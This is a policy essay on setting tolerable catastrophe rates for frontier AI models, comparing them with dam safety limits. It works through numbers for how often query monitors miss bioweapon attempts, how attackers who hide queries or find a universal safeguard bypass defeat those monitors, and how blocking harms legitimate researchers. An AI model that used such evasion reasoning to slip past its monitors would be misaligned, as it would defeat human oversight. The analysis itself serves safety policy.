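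It also doesn't give a tolerable level of risk. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the result as a word such as "moderate", which a regulator can't add up across companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. If 15 companies each accepted a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, they would together cause about one catastrophe every 670 years on average. A regulator that wanted no more than one every 10,000 years would have to limit each company to a yearly chance of about 1 in 150,000.

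The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for these models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies should divide responsibility for risk among their own staff.

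Even so, the companies choose much of what the Commission enforces. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that deciding what counts as safe, or when to stop testing, is a value judgement that companies don't have to disclose as one. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. This would help outsiders compare companies, and it would help more if each company also had to publish how many catastrophes a year it considers tolerable.

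### Who should choose the number

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to developers choosing the tolerable failure rate at all. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and elected governments should decide whether to accept it. On this view, an AI company that sets its own limit is deciding how many deaths are acceptable, although nobody gave it that authority and it profits from a lenient limit.

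Their main concern is military AI, and they consider many of the catastrophes that AI companies discuss to be speculative. But the objection applies at least as strongly to biological weapons, because many of the people who would die never used the model. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, but they encourage companies to experiment with their own in the meantime. This seems reasonable, because a company that releases a model has accepted some risk whether or not it specifies how much.

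The older US safety limits were probably set less democratically than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. They write that broad public deliberation largely established these limits, but the Bureau of Reclamation set its own guidelines for the dams it owns, and other regulators often copied each other's numbers. Starr himself suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, the same figure as the bureau's threshold. Unlike an AI company, the bureau answers to Congress and doesn't profit from accepting more risk. It also publishes its threshold and its reasons, which AI companies could do now without waiting for a law.

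### One threshold worked three ways

The numbers in this example are invented. People make 200 serious attempts a year to cause a catastrophe with a model's help. If the safeguards fail, the model's help gives an attempt an added 1% chance of success. The developer, or its regulator, will tolerate 10^-4 added catastrophes a year, or one in 10,000 years. The allowed failure rate per attempt is then:

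**0.0001 ÷ (200 × 0.01) = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000**

Engineers grade protective systems by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. A system at level 4, the highest, fails between 1 and 10 times in 100,000 demands, so the developer would need safeguards of that standard.

Some AI safety researchers argue that monitoring can work well even if each check is weak. In their example, a person needs 100 answers to build a biological weapon, and the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each query. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the developer would catch about 99.4% of attempts.

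That is impressive for such weak checks, but 0.6% is more than 100 times the allowed rate and corresponds to a level 2 system. With 200 attempts a year, the chance that at least one person gets through is about 70%, and we should expect about 0.012 catastrophes a year, or one every 84 years.

If the checks are independent, a fairly small improvement would be enough. Monitors that catch 9.5% of queries instead of 5% would miss fewer attempts than the limit of 5 in 100,000. But if the person needs only ten answers, those better monitors would miss 37% of attempts. And if one attacker in 1,000 knows how to hide every query, the failure rate can't fall below 0.1%, 20 times the limit.

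The researchers also propose that the developer tighten its monitoring or close the service once the FBI has more than three open investigations into people trying to use it to build weapons. If there were 200 attempts a year and the monitors caught most of them, the developer would reach that point in little more than a week. This rule is valuable because it responds to the number of attempts, which nobody knows before release.

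The worst-case method assumes that safeguards always fail, so all 200 attempts get through and 1% of them succeed. That is two expected catastrophes a year, 20,000 times the tolerance, so the developer can't release the model. To pass this test, the model could add no more than a 1-in-2-million chance of success to each attempt. Better monitoring doesn't change this result, which is an advantage of the method if the monitors are unreliable but a drawback if they work well.

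The developer might assume that its safeguards stop every attacker unless there is a bypass that defeats them completely and that every attacker can learn. If such a bypass has a 5% chance of existing and would work all year, it alone adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 expected catastrophes a year, a thousand times the tolerance.

| Assumption | Attempts that get through | Expected catastrophes a year | Compared with the tolerance |
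|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards just meet the limit | 0.005% | 0.0001 | Equal |
| Monitors catch 5% of queries | 0.6% | 0.012 | About 120 times |
| 5% chance of a shared bypass | 5% on average | 0.1 | 1,000 times |
| Safeguards always fail | 100% | 2 | 20,000 times |

If attempts are spread evenly over the year, closing the bypass within a month lowers the expected figure to about 0.008. Closing it within a day lowers the figure to about 0.0003, which is still nearly three times the tolerance. The assumed 5% may also be too low, since the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though not every vulnerability works for everyone.

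A tolerance of 10^-4 isn't especially strict. If each catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the Bureau of Reclamation's threshold for a single dam is 100 times stricter. However, a model used worldwide is more like all of the bureau's dams together than a single dam. If each of the bureau's 360 dams and dikes had a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of failure, the total would be 3.6 × 10^-4, more than three times the developer's limit.

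### What caution costs

A stricter limit on dam failures usually requires a larger spillway. In an invented example, a dam failure would kill 100 people, and a $50 million upgrade cuts the yearly chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over a century, the upgrade saves 0.9 lives on average, at about $56 million per life. A second $50 million upgrade that cut the chance to 1 in a million would cost about $560 million per life saved. The owner could probably save more people by spending that money on another dam, which is why the bureau's line stops at 1 in a million.

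AI safeguards impose a similar burden, much of it on harmless users. The monitoring proposal assumes that people can review the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. If a model for biologists receives a million queries a day, they would have to review 365,000 a year. At most about 1,000 of these would concern the 200 real attempts, so reviewers would see more than 360 harmless queries for every dangerous one. At five minutes each, the reviews would occupy about 15 people full-time. If catching 9.5% of dangerous queries meant flagging 1% of all queries, the reviews would occupy about 150 people.

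Blocking those queries instead of reviewing them would save the reviewers' time but inconvenience users. At a 1% block rate, someone who asks 50 questions a day would be blocked every other day on average. A vaccine researcher is more likely than a school pupil to ask questions that resemble an attacker's, so the people with the best use for the model would be refused most often. Some would switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and the stricter developer would lose customers without making the public much safer.

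Delay also does harm if a model would help people. Suppose a model's contribution to medicine would save 120 lives a year, so a month's delay loses ten lives, and each catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. Leaving shared bypasses aside, expected deaths are about 118 a year with the weaker monitors in the example and one a year with monitors that just meet the tolerance. A month spent making that improvement is clearly worth it. A second month that cut the figure from 1 to 0.1 would lose ten lives to save 0.9 a year. Making up that loss would take 11 years, by which time the developer would surely have replaced the model.

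This is the ALARP rule in numbers, and it supports a good deal of caution, but only up to a point. The weak point is the estimate of benefits, because a company can easily exaggerate how many lives its model would save. If a rival's model would do the same work, delaying its release does little harm. A month's delay also usually postpones benefits without eliminating them, while a catastrophe can't be undone.

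Withdrawing a model also takes it away from people who defend computer networks. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, defenders, like everyone else, lost access for nearly three weeks, while attackers could still use other models. If a model enabled 10 serious cyberattacks a year but helped defenders prevent 30, withdrawing it would mean 20 more attacks a year. A developer whose risk threshold counted only the 10 enabled attacks would still withdraw it. The balance is probably less favourable for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

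Developers can reduce some of these drawbacks of caution by giving different people different access. The European code lists access for vetted users as one possible safeguard, and says companies should try to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". The paper containing the monitoring illustration suggests removing sensitive biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate, closely monitored version to people who need it. Vetting favors large drug companies, which can prove their good intentions more easily than a student or a small laboratory in a poor country can.

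### The inputs that matter most

In the threshold formula, halving the number of attempts has the same effect as halving the chance that an attempt succeeds. The result depends most on these two inputs, which are also the least certain. If there could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000 attempts a year, and the added chance of success could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the allowed failure rate ranges from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2 million. Monitors that miss 0.6% of attempts would almost meet the first limit, but their failure rate would be 12,000 times the second.

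Companies can't narrow the first of these ranges on their own. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on how many people want to cause harm and what those people can do. A government could give developers a rough range, such as 10 to 50 serious attempts a year, without revealing how it knows. It would also help if companies used a common format to report the attempts they caught.

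Laboratory trials can narrow the estimate of how much a model raises someone's chance of success. The trial with 153 novices did this only for novices using models from mid-2025, and the most useful next trial would test trained biologists with current models. The same trials could count how many answers people need from the model. That number deserves more attention than it gets, because monitors that catch 9.5% of queries work very well against someone who needs 100 answers but poorly against someone who needs ten.

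The chance of a shared bypass is the hardest input to measure. Developers could record, for each release, whether anyone found a universal bypass within a year and how long it stayed open. But by the same reasoning as the rule of three, 20 releases without a universal bypass would show only that the chance is below about 14%. It would take 59 such releases to show that it is below 5%, and about 60,000 to show that it is below the 1 in 20,000 that the example allows.

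No developer will ever have such a record, so developers can't meet this tolerance by showing that a bypass is unlikely. They would have to reduce the harm a bypass could do. Finding and closing a bypass within a day cuts the expected harm by a factor of 365 compared with leaving it open all year. Barriers outside the model, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, work against every bypass. If they stopped nine in ten of the people who got past the safeguards, every figure in the table would fall tenfold, including the one for safeguards that always fail.
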